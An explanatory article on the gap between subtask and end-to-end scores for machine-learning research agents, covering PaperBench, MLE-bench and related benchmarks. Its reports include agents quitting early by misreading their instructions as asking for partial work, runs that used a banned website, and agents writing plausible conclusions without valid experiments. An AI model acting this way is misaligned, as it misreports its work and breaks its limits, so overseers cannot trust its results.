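# Gaps between subtask scores and end-to-end scores of machine-learning research agents

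## What are subtask scores and end-to-end scores, and when do they differ?

A machine-learning research agent is a language model that works on a research task in a loop. It reads files, writes and runs code, looks at the output and chooses its next step, until it stops or runs out of time. A program called a scaffold supplies the model's prompts and tools (a command line, a file editor, sometimes a web browser) and runs the loop. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, classes a system as an autonomous research agent if the system, not a human, selects the next action within at least one stage of the research.

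Researchers test these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks and scoring rules. A subtask score covers one part of the work, such as whether the code looks correct, while an end-to-end score depends only on whether the whole job produced a correct result. The two scores often differ widely, and the size of the gap depends on both the agent and the scoring rules.

### What an agent does in a run

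Suppose an agent's task is to check a published claim about a new way of training image classifiers. The agent reads the paper and works out which experiment would test the claim. It writes the code, installs the libraries it needs, downloads the data and starts a training job. If the job crashes, the agent reads the error message, changes something and tries again. Once it has results, it compares them with the paper's and writes a report. The full log of these actions and their outputs is called the run's trajectory.

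*FML-bench* (2025), a benchmark in which agents modify existing research code, instructs agents to follow much the same loop. They must understand the task, propose a concrete idea, edit the code without touching read-only files, run a fixed list of commands, diagnose and fix errors, record each change and its result, and repeat until the iteration limit.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchFlow-Eval*, divide a complete project into seven stages: literature review, research claims, method design, experiment planning, execution, analysis of results and paper writing. Each stage normally builds on the one before, and Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Auto-Research* that early errors can grow in later stages. They also note that generated code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm. An agent that forgets a preprocessing step early on may still produce a script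 that runs cleanly and a complete results table. A marker could then judge most of the script competent, yet find that the numbers don't match the paper.

### The scores

A subtask score measures performance on one part of a research task. If an agent is asked to reproduce a paper's findings, and a marker reads its code and finds 80 of 100 required components correctly written, the subtask score for coding is 80%. An end-to-end score measures only whether the whole task ended in a correct result. If the same code does not produce the paper's findings when run, the task adds nothing to the end-to-end score. The gap is the difference between the two scores in percentage points or, where stated, their ratio.

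To grade a large task, benchmark designers usually write a rubric, which is a list or tree of criteria. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) has a tree for each of 20 machine-learning papers that agents must replicate. Each of the smallest criteria, called leaves, gets a pass or a fail. The score of every node above them is the weighted average of the nodes directly below it, up to a single score at the root. A human expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt this way, so a language model, called an LLM judge, does it instead.

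A score that averages over criteria gives partial credit. An agent that meets seven of ten equally weighted criteria earns 70%, even if the three it misses include the paper's main result. A conjunctive score is the share of tasks on which an agent meets every criterion, so a task with seven of ten criteria met counts as a failure. An agent that meets every criterion on three of 20 tasks scores 15%, however close it came on the other 17.

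Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ARE-bench*, a set of 75 tasks from researchers' own unfinished projects, compute both scores from the same pass-or-fail marks. For N tasks, where task c has n(c) checklist items:

partial credit = (1/N) × the sum over all tasks of (items passed in task c ÷ n(c))

conjunctive score = (1/N) × the number of tasks on which all n(c) items pass

The second formula requires an agent to succeed on all the parts together, which removes much of the undeserved credit it could earn if each part were scored separately. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of experiments from published papers, reports that an agent can write a plausible conclusion with no valid experiment behind it, and that mock code can run without an error.

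Reproduction means running existing code and data to obtain a published result again. For example, an agent downloads a paper's repository, gets the code working and reads off the test accuracy. Replication means rebuilding the experiment from the paper's description. The agent sees only the paper, writes all the code itself and tries to reach the same accuracy. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests reproduction, while PaperBench tests replication.

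Not everyone uses "reproducibility" and "replicability" this way. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists incompatible definitions from six contexts, and notes that the Association for Computing Machinery swapped its definitions of the two words. According to *Stability is Stable* (2023), the association's current definitions require the same input data for reproducibility but allow different data and methods for replicability. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) focuses on code and defines replicability as another team getting similar results with code it wrote itself. PaperBench also has a step called reproduction, in which the graders rerun the agent's own script on a fresh machine to check its replication.

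### Three different gaps

People use the word "gap" for at least three comparisons, which are worth keeping apart.

A *stage gap* is the difference between an agent's scores on two stages of the same task. For example, an agent might score 70% for its experiment plan and 40% for carrying it out. Part of this gap can come from flaws in the plan that lower the execution score. Jiang and colleagues therefore also use stagewise runs, in which each stage starts from correct inputs derived from a published paper instead of the agent's earlier output. Comparing these with ordinary runs shows how much the agent's earlier work lowered its later scores.

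A *threshold gap* is the difference between scores when the same output is judged by a lenient standard and by a strict one. On Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, an agent's entry may be a valid submission, meaning that it has the correct format and the grader can score it, without coming near a medal. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses the medal rate as its headline figure, which is the share of attempts that would have won at least bronze in the original competition.

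Lin and colleagues show how much the scoring standard alone can change pass rates. They kept the agents' deliveries and the judge's verdicts fixed and changed only which checklist items counted. When only the explicit delivery terms and general professional norms counted, three models each passed about 69% of tasks. Their pass rates fell to between 28% and 40% when requirements from earlier in the project and from its existing files also counted.

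A *size gap* is the difference in scale between a small task, such as filling in one missing function in a finished codebase, and a whole project, such as reproducing an entire paper. Kon and colleagues allowed their agents at most 40 minutes for an experiment, whereas a PaperBench paper takes human experts at least several days.

A 30-point gap means something different in each case, so ranking benchmarks by the width of their gap mixes different kinds of difference. A threshold gap is never negative, because applying a stricter standard to the same output can't raise the score, and anyone can widen the gap by adding criteria. A stage gap can be positive or negative, and it reflects differences between two rubrics as well as two stages, so the planning criteria may have been easier to satisfy. With a size gap, the tasks differ, and usually the papers, time limits and graders do too. Any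 of these could account for the 30 points.

### Why the parts do not fix the whole

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, and a judge marks four criteria on each: the design is sound (A), the code is correct (B), the code runs (C) and the conclusion is right (D). If the agent meets each criterion on exactly six tasks, it could meet all four on anywhere from zero to six tasks.

That depends on where the misses fall. If they all fall on the same four tasks, the answer is 60%:

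| Criterion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | 60% |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | 60% |
| C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | 60% |
| D | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | 60% |
| All four | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | **60%** |

Spread the misses over seven tasks and it drops to 30%:

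| Criterion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | 60% |
| C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
| D | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 60% |
| All four | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | **30%** |

Spread them over all ten and nothing is left:

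| Criterion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
| C | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 60% |
| D | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
| All four | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | **0%** |

Partial credit is 60% in every case because the agent always earns 24 of the 40 marks. Other arrangements of those marks give end-to-end scores of 10%, 20%, 40% and 50%. The end-to-end score also depends on the pass mark. Requiring three criteria instead of four for a pass would raise it from 0% to 40% in the last table but would not change it in the first.

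If an agent met each of four criteria on 60% of tasks and the criteria were independent, we would expect it to meet all four on about 13% of tasks (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Research criteria are rarely independent. Code that never runs cannot produce a matching result, for example, so failures tend to occur on the same tasks. This raises the share of tasks on which the agent meets all four criteria towards its lowest score on any single criterion.

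The general rule is as follows. If an agent meets k criteria on shares p₁, p₂, …, pₖ of the same tasks, the share J on which it meets all of them satisfies

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ J ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₖ)

The upper limit holds because a task that meets every criterion also meets the hardest one. For the lower limit, an agent misses criterion i on a share 1 − pᵢ of the tasks, and the end-to-end score is lowest when the misses overlap as little as possible. If no two misses fall on the same task, the share of failed tasks is k − (p₁ + … + pₖ), which leaves a success share of (p₁ + … + pₖ) − (k − 1). If that is negative, the lower limit is zero. In the example, the part scores sum to 2.4, and 2.4 − 3 is below zero, so the lower limit is zero.

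*Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) attributes the lower limit to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet's 1935 work. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, describes such limits as the best possible when one knows only the separate probabilities, and extends them to the probability that at least a given number of n events occur. Salako's formulas imply that the agent above could meet at least three of its four criteria on between 20% and 80% of tasks.

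The lower limit on the end-to-end score is seldom useful in practice. With four criteria, the average part score must exceed 75% before the limit rises above zero. With 16, about the length of an average ARE-bench checklist, it must exceed 93.75%. Models can therefore rank differently on the two scores. Lin and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-Max fully completed more tasks than GLM-5.3-Flash (37.8% against 30.7%) but passed a slightly smaller average share of checklist items (85.5% against 86.7%).

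Both limits also hold only if every score comes from the same tasks. Kon and colleagues checked execution on only a subset of runs, and in one row of their results the stricter score (3.0%) is higher than the looser one (2.0%).

### Points and ratios

Suppose a new agent raises the subtask score from 40% to 80% and the end-to-end score from 5% to 20%. The gap grows from 35 to 60 percentage points, but the ratio falls from 8 to 4, so someone could report that the gap widened or that it narrowed by choosing the measure. Chan and colleagues' results show the same pattern for two OpenAI models run in the same scaffold. From GPT-4o to o1-preview, the difference between the valid-submission rate and the medal rate grew from 46 to 66 points, while the ratio fell from 6.3 to 4.9.

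Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, worked out when the difference and the ratio between two populations' disease rates move in opposite directions, and the same algebra applies to scores. Let p and q be the higher and lower starting scores, and δp and δq their gains. The difference grows when δp > δq. The ratio grows only when δp/p > δq/q, meaning the higher score gains more in proportion to its starting value. So the difference grows while the ratio shrinks whenever the lower score gains fewer points but a larger proportion.

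The difference and the ratio between two scores are most likely to move in opposite directions when the lower score is tiny. Moonesinghe and Beckles calculated that, under random increases, the two measures move in the same direction 97% of the time from starting rates of 20% and 19%, but only half the time from 20% and 0.1%. The same problem arises when an agent's end-to-end score is close to zero. At 1%, one extra success in 100 tasks halves the ratio of subtask score to end-to-end score, and at zero the ratio is undefined. The difference, however, can make a large relative drop look small, since a tenfold drop from 4% to 0.4% is only 3.6 percentage points. A claim about a trend should therefore report both measures, and preferably the two scores as well.

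### What the main benchmarks count

Jiang and colleagues describe some benchmarks, including RE-Bench and MLAgentBench, as measuring how much an agent's experiments improve a task metric. Full success on such a metric is undefined until someone picks a threshold, as MLE-bench does with Kaggle medals. The benchmarks below state more explicitly what the agent must achieve.

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What it must deliver | Which part graders can score | What counts as full success |
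|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench (hardest level), by Siegel and colleagues | A paper's code and data with a README file, but no ready-made software environment | Answers to questions about the code's output | Easier levels isolate reading finished output, or running a supplied environment | Every answer is correct |
| PaperBench, by Starace and colleagues | A paper and clarifications, without the authors' code | A code repository with a script that reruns the experiments | Leaf criteria for code, execution and matching results | Every leaf criterion passes after a rerun on a fresh machine |
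| PaperBench Code-Dev, by Starace and colleagues | The same | A code repository | Code criteria only; graders run nothing | Every code criterion passes on reading |
| EXP-Bench, by Kon and colleagues | A research question, an outline of the method and an incomplete repository | An experimental design, code changes and a conclusion | Design, implementation, execution and conclusion | All parts are correct and the code runs |
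| MLE-bench, by Chan and colleagues | A Kaggle competition's description and data | A file of predictions | Whether the submission is valid | The entry reaches at least the bronze threshold |
| ResearchFlow-Eval, by Jiang and colleagues | A research brief and data | Documents, code and results for seven stages | Rubric items for each stage | No single pass mark; judges count the required claims that meet their criteria |
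| ARE-bench, by Lin and colleagues | A request and the files of an unfinished project | The requested files | The share of checklist items that pass | Every applicable item passes |

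## How much is lost between written code and matching results in PaperBench?

PaperBench separately grades an agent's code, whether the code runs, and whether the results match the paper's, so its scores show how much performance drops between writing the code and matching the results. When Starace and colleagues released the benchmark in April 2025, their two best agents got about 35% and 43% of the required code right but matched less than 1% of the results. Human researchers who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs also scored much lower on results than on code, though their proportional drop was smaller.

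### How the test works

The 20 papers were Spotlight or Oral papers at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Starace and colleagues excluded pure theory and papers that needed several machines for training, relied on closed models such as GPT-4, or required new data from human participants. They approached 42 authors, 20 of whom agreed to help with a rubric. These filters probably make the set easier for agents than a random sample of machine-learning research.

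Two engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's authors corrected and approved it. This took several weeks per paper. They kept splitting requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes, which produced 8,316 leaf criteria in total. The agent never sees the rubric, and it may browse the web but not open the authors' code. A search of the logs found that 10 of 646 runs had used a banned site, and those runs scored zero.

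In the 2025 experiments, each agent had up to 12 hours on a machine with one Nvidia A10 graphics processor. The graders rerun the agent's script, reproduce.sh, on a fresh machine, and it has to run all the experiments. The script can fail if the agent installed a library by hand and didn't add that step to it. Result files left over from the agent's own session don't count, because the graders look only at files that the script created or changed.

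Each leaf criterion is one of three types. The examples below come from the rubric for a paper on predicting which examples a language model will forget after further training.

| Type | Example of a leaf | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Code Development | The agent has written code that generates a model's predictions on a given test set and grades them by exact match | Documentation, source code and reproduce.sh |
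| Execution | The script has run the evaluation on every combination of model, dataset and training setup, and recorded the scores | The same, plus the log of the script's run |
| Result Match | The recorded scores show that removing one component of the method makes the predictions worse | Documentation, reproduce.sh, the log and the output files, but no source code |

A Code Development leaf passes if the code looks correct to the judge, whether or not it runs. An attempt without a reproduce.sh gets zero on every Execution and Result Match leaf. According to the instructions given to agents, graders will check the results for the paper's general trends and allow a reasonable margin of error.

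In principle, a rubric could consist only of Result Match leaves, since replicating a paper means matching its results. Starace and colleagues added the other two types so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. Correct code would produce the right results when run, so they also considered a rubric made only of code criteria. They rejected it as the main test because nobody can reliably tell whether code is correct just by reading it.

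### Adding up a small rubric

To see how the weighted averages work in practice, take a made-up paper whose rubric has two branches, "the method is implemented" (weight 2) and "the main experiment is replicated" (weight 3). The method branch holds four Code Development leaves of equal weight. The experiment branch holds:

- one Code Development leaf for the experiment's code (weight 1)
- one node for the training runs (weight 1), with two equal Execution leaves under it
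- one Result Match leaf for the paper's finding (weight 2)

Suppose an agent passes three of the four method leaves, the leaf for the experiment's code and one of the two training runs, and its output does not match the paper's finding. The scores then climb the tree like this:

method branch = 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75

training runs = 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5

experiment branch = (1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) ÷ 4 = 0.375

whole paper = (2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.375) ÷ 5 = 0.525

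So the agent scores 52.5% without matching the paper's only result. It passes five of the eight leaves (62.5%), but the weights lower its score.

Another way to get the same total is to work out how much each leaf is worth to the whole. At each level from the root down to the leaf, divide the node's weight by the total weight of its group of siblings, then multiply these fractions together. The Result Match leaf, for instance, is worth 3/5 × 2/4 = 0.30, three times as much as any one of the method leaves. Grouping the leaves by type gives:

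| Type | Weight available | Weight earned | Score for the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Development | 0.55 | 0.45 | 82% |
| Execution | 0.15 | 0.075 | 50% |
| Result Match | 0.30 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1.00 | 0.525 | 52.5% |

The last column shows the weight earned divided by the weight available within each type. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a later benchmark that extends replication tests to other sciences, calculates its separate modeling, execution and validation scores the same way.

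The real rubrics contain 3,674 Code Development leaves (44%), 4,076 Execution leaves (49%) and 566 Result Match leaves (7%). These totals are a poor guide to what drives the score, because every paper counts equally in the final average, however many leaves its rubric has. One paper, on training neural networks to solve physics equations, supplies 1,815 of the Execution leaves, and the paper on forgetting has 872 Code Development leaves out of 921. Averaging the shares across papers gives about 53% Code Development, 33% Execution and 14% Result Match. Even these figures ignore the weights, which reflect how important each requirement is to the paper, so a few Result Match leaves can count for more than dozens of Code Development leaves.

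### The scores by type

Starace and colleagues tested two scaffolds. BasicAgent lets the model end its run when it decides it has finished. IterativeAgent removes that option and prompts the model to take one step at a time. The table shows scores for the strongest agents and the human baseline, in percent.

| Who | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | Whole rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
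| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 21.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent | 27.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 16.1 |
| o1, BasicAgent | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 26.0 |
| Best of three human attempts (three papers only) | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 | 41.4 |

GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did much worse with BasicAgent. They all scored below 10% on code and no higher than 1% on execution.

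Claude 3.5 Sonnet with BasicAgent scored 34.7 points lower on matching results than on writing code, and 33.6 of those points were lost by the execution stage. For o1 with IterativeAgent, 38.8 of 43.3 points were lost by that stage. Starace and colleagues take this to mean that the models could write a lot of code but could not integrate, test and run it successfully. The scores fit that explanation, but an Execution leaf can also fail without a crash, because the agent never wrote the code for that experiment or left it out of reproduce.sh.

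The differences between the agents' execution scores are less certain than those between their code scores. On execution, o1 scored 4.5% in its ordinary IterativeAgent runs, with a standard error of 1.5 points, and 7.4% in the 36-hour version, with a standard error of 1.1, so the true gap could easily be smaller than 2.9 points. Scores also varied widely between runs on the same paper. On one paper about statistical inference, o3-mini with IterativeAgent scored 68%, 54% and 14% in three runs, although its average over all papers was 8.5%.

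### How much of the headline was code?

Nearly all of the points in the headline scores of 21.0% and 24.4% came from code that the judge had only read, so the scores do not measure the share of research that an agent replicated.

The published scores are enough for a rough estimate. Suppose that code carries a share w of the total weight. If execution carried all the rest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores would have to satisfy

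35.4w + 1.8(1 − w) = 21.0

which gives w = 0.571, and code would have contributed 35.4 × 0.571 = 20.2 of the 21.0 points. If Result Match carried all the rest, the 1.8 would become 0.7, and code would have contributed 20.7 points. The truth should lie somewhere between, so code supplied roughly 96% to 99% of the headline. For o1 with IterativeAgent the same sums give between 22.2 and 24.4 of the 24.4 points, or 91% to 100%.

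This estimate is approximate because it assumes that code has the same weight in every paper, when the rubrics differ a lot, and because it uses rounded averages. A cruder method, which replaces the weights with the average leaf shares of 53%, 33% and 14%, gives similar results. It predicts overall scores of 19.5% for Claude and 24.5% for o1, with code supplying about 96% and 94% of those scores.

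An agent could therefore write all the required code correctly, run none of it and still score above 50% on PaperBench. Only the Result Match score measures whether the agent got any of the paper's results, and an overall score in the twenties, or even the forties, is very weak evidence that it did.

### What the agents did with their time

Starace and colleagues read several logs and found that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, writing that it had either finished or hit a problem it could not solve. Most of the time, models justified stopping by claiming that their instructions asked for only a partial replication. The instructions do tell agents that they may not have time for everything and will earn partial credit, but also to keep working until they have reproduced all the core contributions.

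Taking away the option to stop nearly doubled o1's overall score, from 13.2% to 24.4%, and raised o3-mini's from 2.6% to 8.5%. Claude's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, perhaps because Starace and colleagues had tuned the new prompts in a way that suited OpenAI's models. The extra working time improved only o1's code score, which rose from 19.5% to 43.3%. Its execution score, for getting code to run, slipped from 5.7% to 4.5%, and its results score stayed at zero.

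Starace and colleagues also let o1 run for 36 hours and graded snapshots of its work along the way. On the four papers that humans also attempted, its score mostly levelled off after the first hour. The code score was about the same as in the ordinary 12-hour runs (42.4% against 43.3%), and the execution and results scores were slightly higher. The model seems to have spent some of the extra time getting existing code to run, but its Result Match score was still only 1.4%.

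The agents' reproduce.sh scripts ran for 5.5 minutes on average. The instructions said that a script could run for up to seven days, but the graders stopped scripts after 12 hours. Every script finished within that limit, so a lack of time on the graders' machine cannot explain the low execution scores. A script might have ended so soon because it crashed, ran a toy version of the experiment, or covered only a few of the experiments, and the average does not separate these cases. In any of them, the output would be missing most experiments that involve training a neural network at realistic scale.

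### Why humans dropped too

Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning to provide a human baseline. They collected three independent attempts at each of four papers, assigning participants to the papers that the participants felt most confident about. Participants worked part-time for up to four weeks and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After the first week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. Three of these attempts, on papers about simulation-based inference, reinforcement learning and text generation, reached 48 hours and averaged 41.4%. On the same three papers, o1 scored 26.6%. It was ahead early on, while the humans were perhaps still digesting the papers, but they overtook it after about 24 hours.

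The comparison slightly favors the humans because it uses their best attempt at each paper. In its ordinary 12-hour runs with IterativeAgent, o1 averaged 20.0% on these three papers, but counting only its best run on each would raise that to 25.6%.

Even with that advantage, the humans' scores fell from 72.4% on code to 20.4% on execution and 8.9% on results. They lost 63.5 points between code and results, more than any agent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet with BasicAgent lost 34.7), but they had more points to lose because they started much higher. They lost a smaller share of their code score, which was about 8 times their results score, while Claude's was about 50 times.

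If trained researchers lose almost nine-tenths of their score between writing code and matching results, the agents' loss must come partly from the test. Several features of PaperBench would cause a steep drop for almost anyone.

One explanation is that a result depends on many pieces of code at once, while each piece earns credit separately, so a moderate difference in code quality can become a very large difference in results. For example, if a result needed five independent components, a worker with the humans' code score of 72.4% would get all five right about 20% of the time, and one with Claude's 35.4% about 0.6% of the time. PaperBench's rubrics don't record which code criteria a given result depends on, so nobody can do this calculation properly from the published data.

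The time limit also matters, because the 48 hours included time when experiments ran unattended. A participant who had written most of the code by then may not have finished the experiments. Human scores were still well short of 100%, and the data don't show how high they would have gone with more time.

The format is strict, too. The authors' own repositories would not get full marks, because they are often incomplete or contain bugs. They also lack a reproduce.sh, so one submitted unchanged would score zero on execution and results, even if its code had produced every number in the published paper. The code scores themselves may be somewhat unreliable, because the automated judge agrees with human graders less on code than on results.

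For these reasons, the 2025 agents' Result Match scores should be compared with the humans' 8.9%, the best available baseline, rather than with 100%. This baseline is weak because it covers only three papers, whose rubrics contain just 43 Result Match leaves in total, and because the participants had chosen papers they felt comfortable with. Still, 0.7% is far below 8.9%, and the humans also led on execution (20.4% against 7.4% for the best agent).

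### What the code-only version can tell us

On the full test, a 12-hour run of o1 cost about $400 per paper in model fees, or $8,000 for all 20 papers, and the judge cost another $66 per paper. To reduce these costs, Starace and colleagues released the code-only version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which doesn't need a graphics processor and costs about $10 per paper to grade.

With IterativeAgent, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full test. Almost all of this 19-point difference comes from Code-Dev leaving execution and results out of the score. On the code leaves of the full test, where it also had to run experiments, o1 scored 43.3%, practically the same as on Code-Dev.

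Starace and colleagues describe Code-Dev scores as weakly correlated with full scores. For o1 the correlation was 0.48, and the fitted line, with both scores written as fractions, was

PB = 0.45 × PBCD + 0.05

where PB is the full PaperBench score and PBCD the Code-Dev score. A Code-Dev score of 80% would predict a full score of 41%, and a perfect one would predict 50%. The line gives 24.5% for o1's own average of 43.4%, very close to the real 24.4%, but that is no evidence of accuracy because a standard fitted line passes through the averages of its data.

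A correlation of 0.48 means that Code-Dev scores account for about 23% of the variation in full scores (0.48 squared), which helps very little with prediction. The standard deviation of o1's full scores across the 20 papers was about 11 points, and knowing a paper's Code-Dev score would reduce the typical error of a guess only to about 9.6 points. If the correlation comes from 20 pairs of scores, one per paper, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.76, or from almost no relationship to a fairly strong one.

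The correlation is weak even though code supplied more than nine-tenths of o1's full score. One likely reason is that code counts for much more in some rubrics than in others, so the same code score can lead to quite different full scores. Another is that agents vary so much from run to run. Neither reason has anything to do with whether good code leads to good results, and the figures can't settle that question for o1 because its Result Match score was zero in these runs.

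A Code-Dev score is therefore reasonable evidence of how much plausible code an agent can write from a paper. A very low score also makes a high score on the full test unlikely, since an agent that has not written the code has nothing to run. A high score does not show that the code runs or that its output matches the paper. The correlation comes from one model in one scaffold, so it is not evidence that different agents would rank in the same order on Code-Dev and the full test.

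Researchers have nonetheless used Code-Dev on its own as a test of replication. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a small subset of Code-Dev to evaluate a method for giving agents structured research knowledge. It stops its agents after an hour because PaperBench found little improvement beyond that point. That finding came from tracking only o1, and another model might make better use of a second hour.

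*ReproAgent* (2026) reports a Code-Dev score of 73.7% for a system built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is slightly above the humans' 72.4% on code, but it covers all 20 papers and doesn't test whether the code runs. Its comparison with older agents also appears to mix the two versions of the benchmark. For one paper, about pruning language models, its table lists Code-Dev scores of 67.8% for the system and 16.6% for Claude with BasicAgent. But 16.6% is the score that Starace and colleagues published for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on that paper's whole rubric, which includes execution and results. The 24.8% listed for the same agent on a second paper is also a whole-rubric score. Some of the apparent 51-point improvement on the pruning paper therefore comes from the change in scoring. Across all 20 papers, the older agent scored 35.4% on code and 21.0% overall.

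## How often does a working entry become a competitive one?

PaperBench's agents never see the rubric, so they have no score to improve while they work. On other benchmarks, agents have a number to improve, such as a model's prediction error or a program's running time. An agent that gets any score on these benchmarks has a working entry, but getting a good score is harder.

MLE-bench shows this most clearly, because researchers have reported valid-entry and medal rates on the same 75 Kaggle competitions since 2024. That year, its best agent produced a valid entry in 83% of attempts but won a medal in 17%. By late 2026, several systems produced a valid entry every time, and the strongest won medals in 71% to 80% of the competitions.

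### How MLE-bench grades an entry

In a Kaggle competition, teams predict the hidden answers to a test set. They can check their progress on a public leaderboard, but some tune their entries to it so closely that the entries do worse on new data. Chan and colleagues therefore compare agents with the private leaderboard, which ranks entries on data that gave the teams no feedback.

MLE-bench uses 75 Kaggle competitions, chosen from the 586 that remained after excluding those run by Kaggle's users. Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition ends, and in those cases MLE-bench usually sets aside a tenth of the public training data as a new test set. It scores the agent's predictions on the test set and finds where that score would have placed on the original leaderboard. During a run, the agent can check with a local server whether its submission file is valid, but not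 how well it would score.

The rank needed for a medal depends on how many teams took part:

| Medal | Under 100 teams | 100–249 teams | 250–999 teams | 1,000 teams or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | Top 40% | Top 40% | Top 100 | Top 10% |
| Silver | Top 20% | Top 20% | Top 50 | Top 5% |
| Gold | Top 10% | Top 10 | Top 10, plus one place per 500 teams | Top 10, plus one place per 500 teams |

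These rules are meant to make a medal about equally hard to win in every competition, but they also change the distance between the median and a bronze. The median entry needs to climb ten places in a competition with 100 teams and 400 places in one with 1,000. An agent can therefore have more or fewer attempts that reach the median but miss a medal simply because the original competition was large or small.

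A perfect score on the benchmark would mean winning medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions, which only nine people had done by October 2024. But the agents have some advantage over the original contestants, because many of the competitions are old and better methods have appeared since.

### The 2024 agents

Each agent had 24 hours per competition and one Nvidia A10 graphics processor. Chan and colleagues tried three scaffolds. AIDE, which is built for Kaggle, generates a tree of candidate programs and keeps prompting the model to debug or improve them until time runs out. MLAB and OpenHands are general-purpose scaffolds that let the model choose its own actions. The table shows the percentage of attempts that reached each standard.

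| Agent | Valid entry | Above median | Bronze | Silver | Gold | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, AIDE | 82.8 | 29.4 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 9.4 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, AIDE | 54.9 | 14.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 8.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIDE | 51.1 | 12.9 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, AIDE | 27.3 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o, OpenHands | 52.0 | 7.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
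| GPT-4o, MLAB | 44.3 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Out of every 100 attempts by o1-preview, about 17 produced no valid entry and 53 produced a valid entry that did not beat the median. About 12 beat the median without winning a medal, and about 17 won a medal. The other models failed to produce a valid entry far more often.

The valid-entry rate is a weak indicator of how good the entries are. GPT-4o produced valid entries at similar rates in all three scaffolds (44% to 55%), yet it won about eleven times as many medals in AIDE as in MLAB. One likely reason is that MLAB and OpenHands tended to end their runs early, sometimes within minutes, although they were instructed to use the full 24 hours.

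When Chan and colleagues counted a competition as won if any of eight attempts earned a medal, o1-preview's medal rate doubled to 34.1%. So in a typical single attempt, it missed about half the medals it could win in eight.

### From 2024 to 2026

By October 2025, some systems rarely produced invalid entries. *The FM Agent* (Li, Wu et al., 2025) describes a Baidu system that evolves a population of candidate programs. The system produced valid entries in 96.89% of attempts, beat the median in 51.56% and won medals in 43.56%. About 45% of attempts ended with a valid entry that was no better than the median.

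*Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) collects later results on all 75 competitions and adds new ones. Its agent keeps a list of what may be limiting its score, tests one possible fix at a time, and then tunes the best version. The next table uses these published rates to show where attempts ended. Each row adds up to 100%.

| Agent | Year | No valid entry | Valid, but not above median | Above median, but no medal | Medal |
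|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AIDE | 2024 | 45.1 | 40.5 | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| o1-preview, AIDE | 2024 | 17.2 | 53.4 | 12.5 | 16.9 |
| ML-Master (DeepSeek-R1) | 2025 | 6.7 | 48.4 | 15.6 | 29.3 |
| R&D-Agent (GPT-5) | 2025 | 46.7 | 12.9 | 5.3 | 35.1 |
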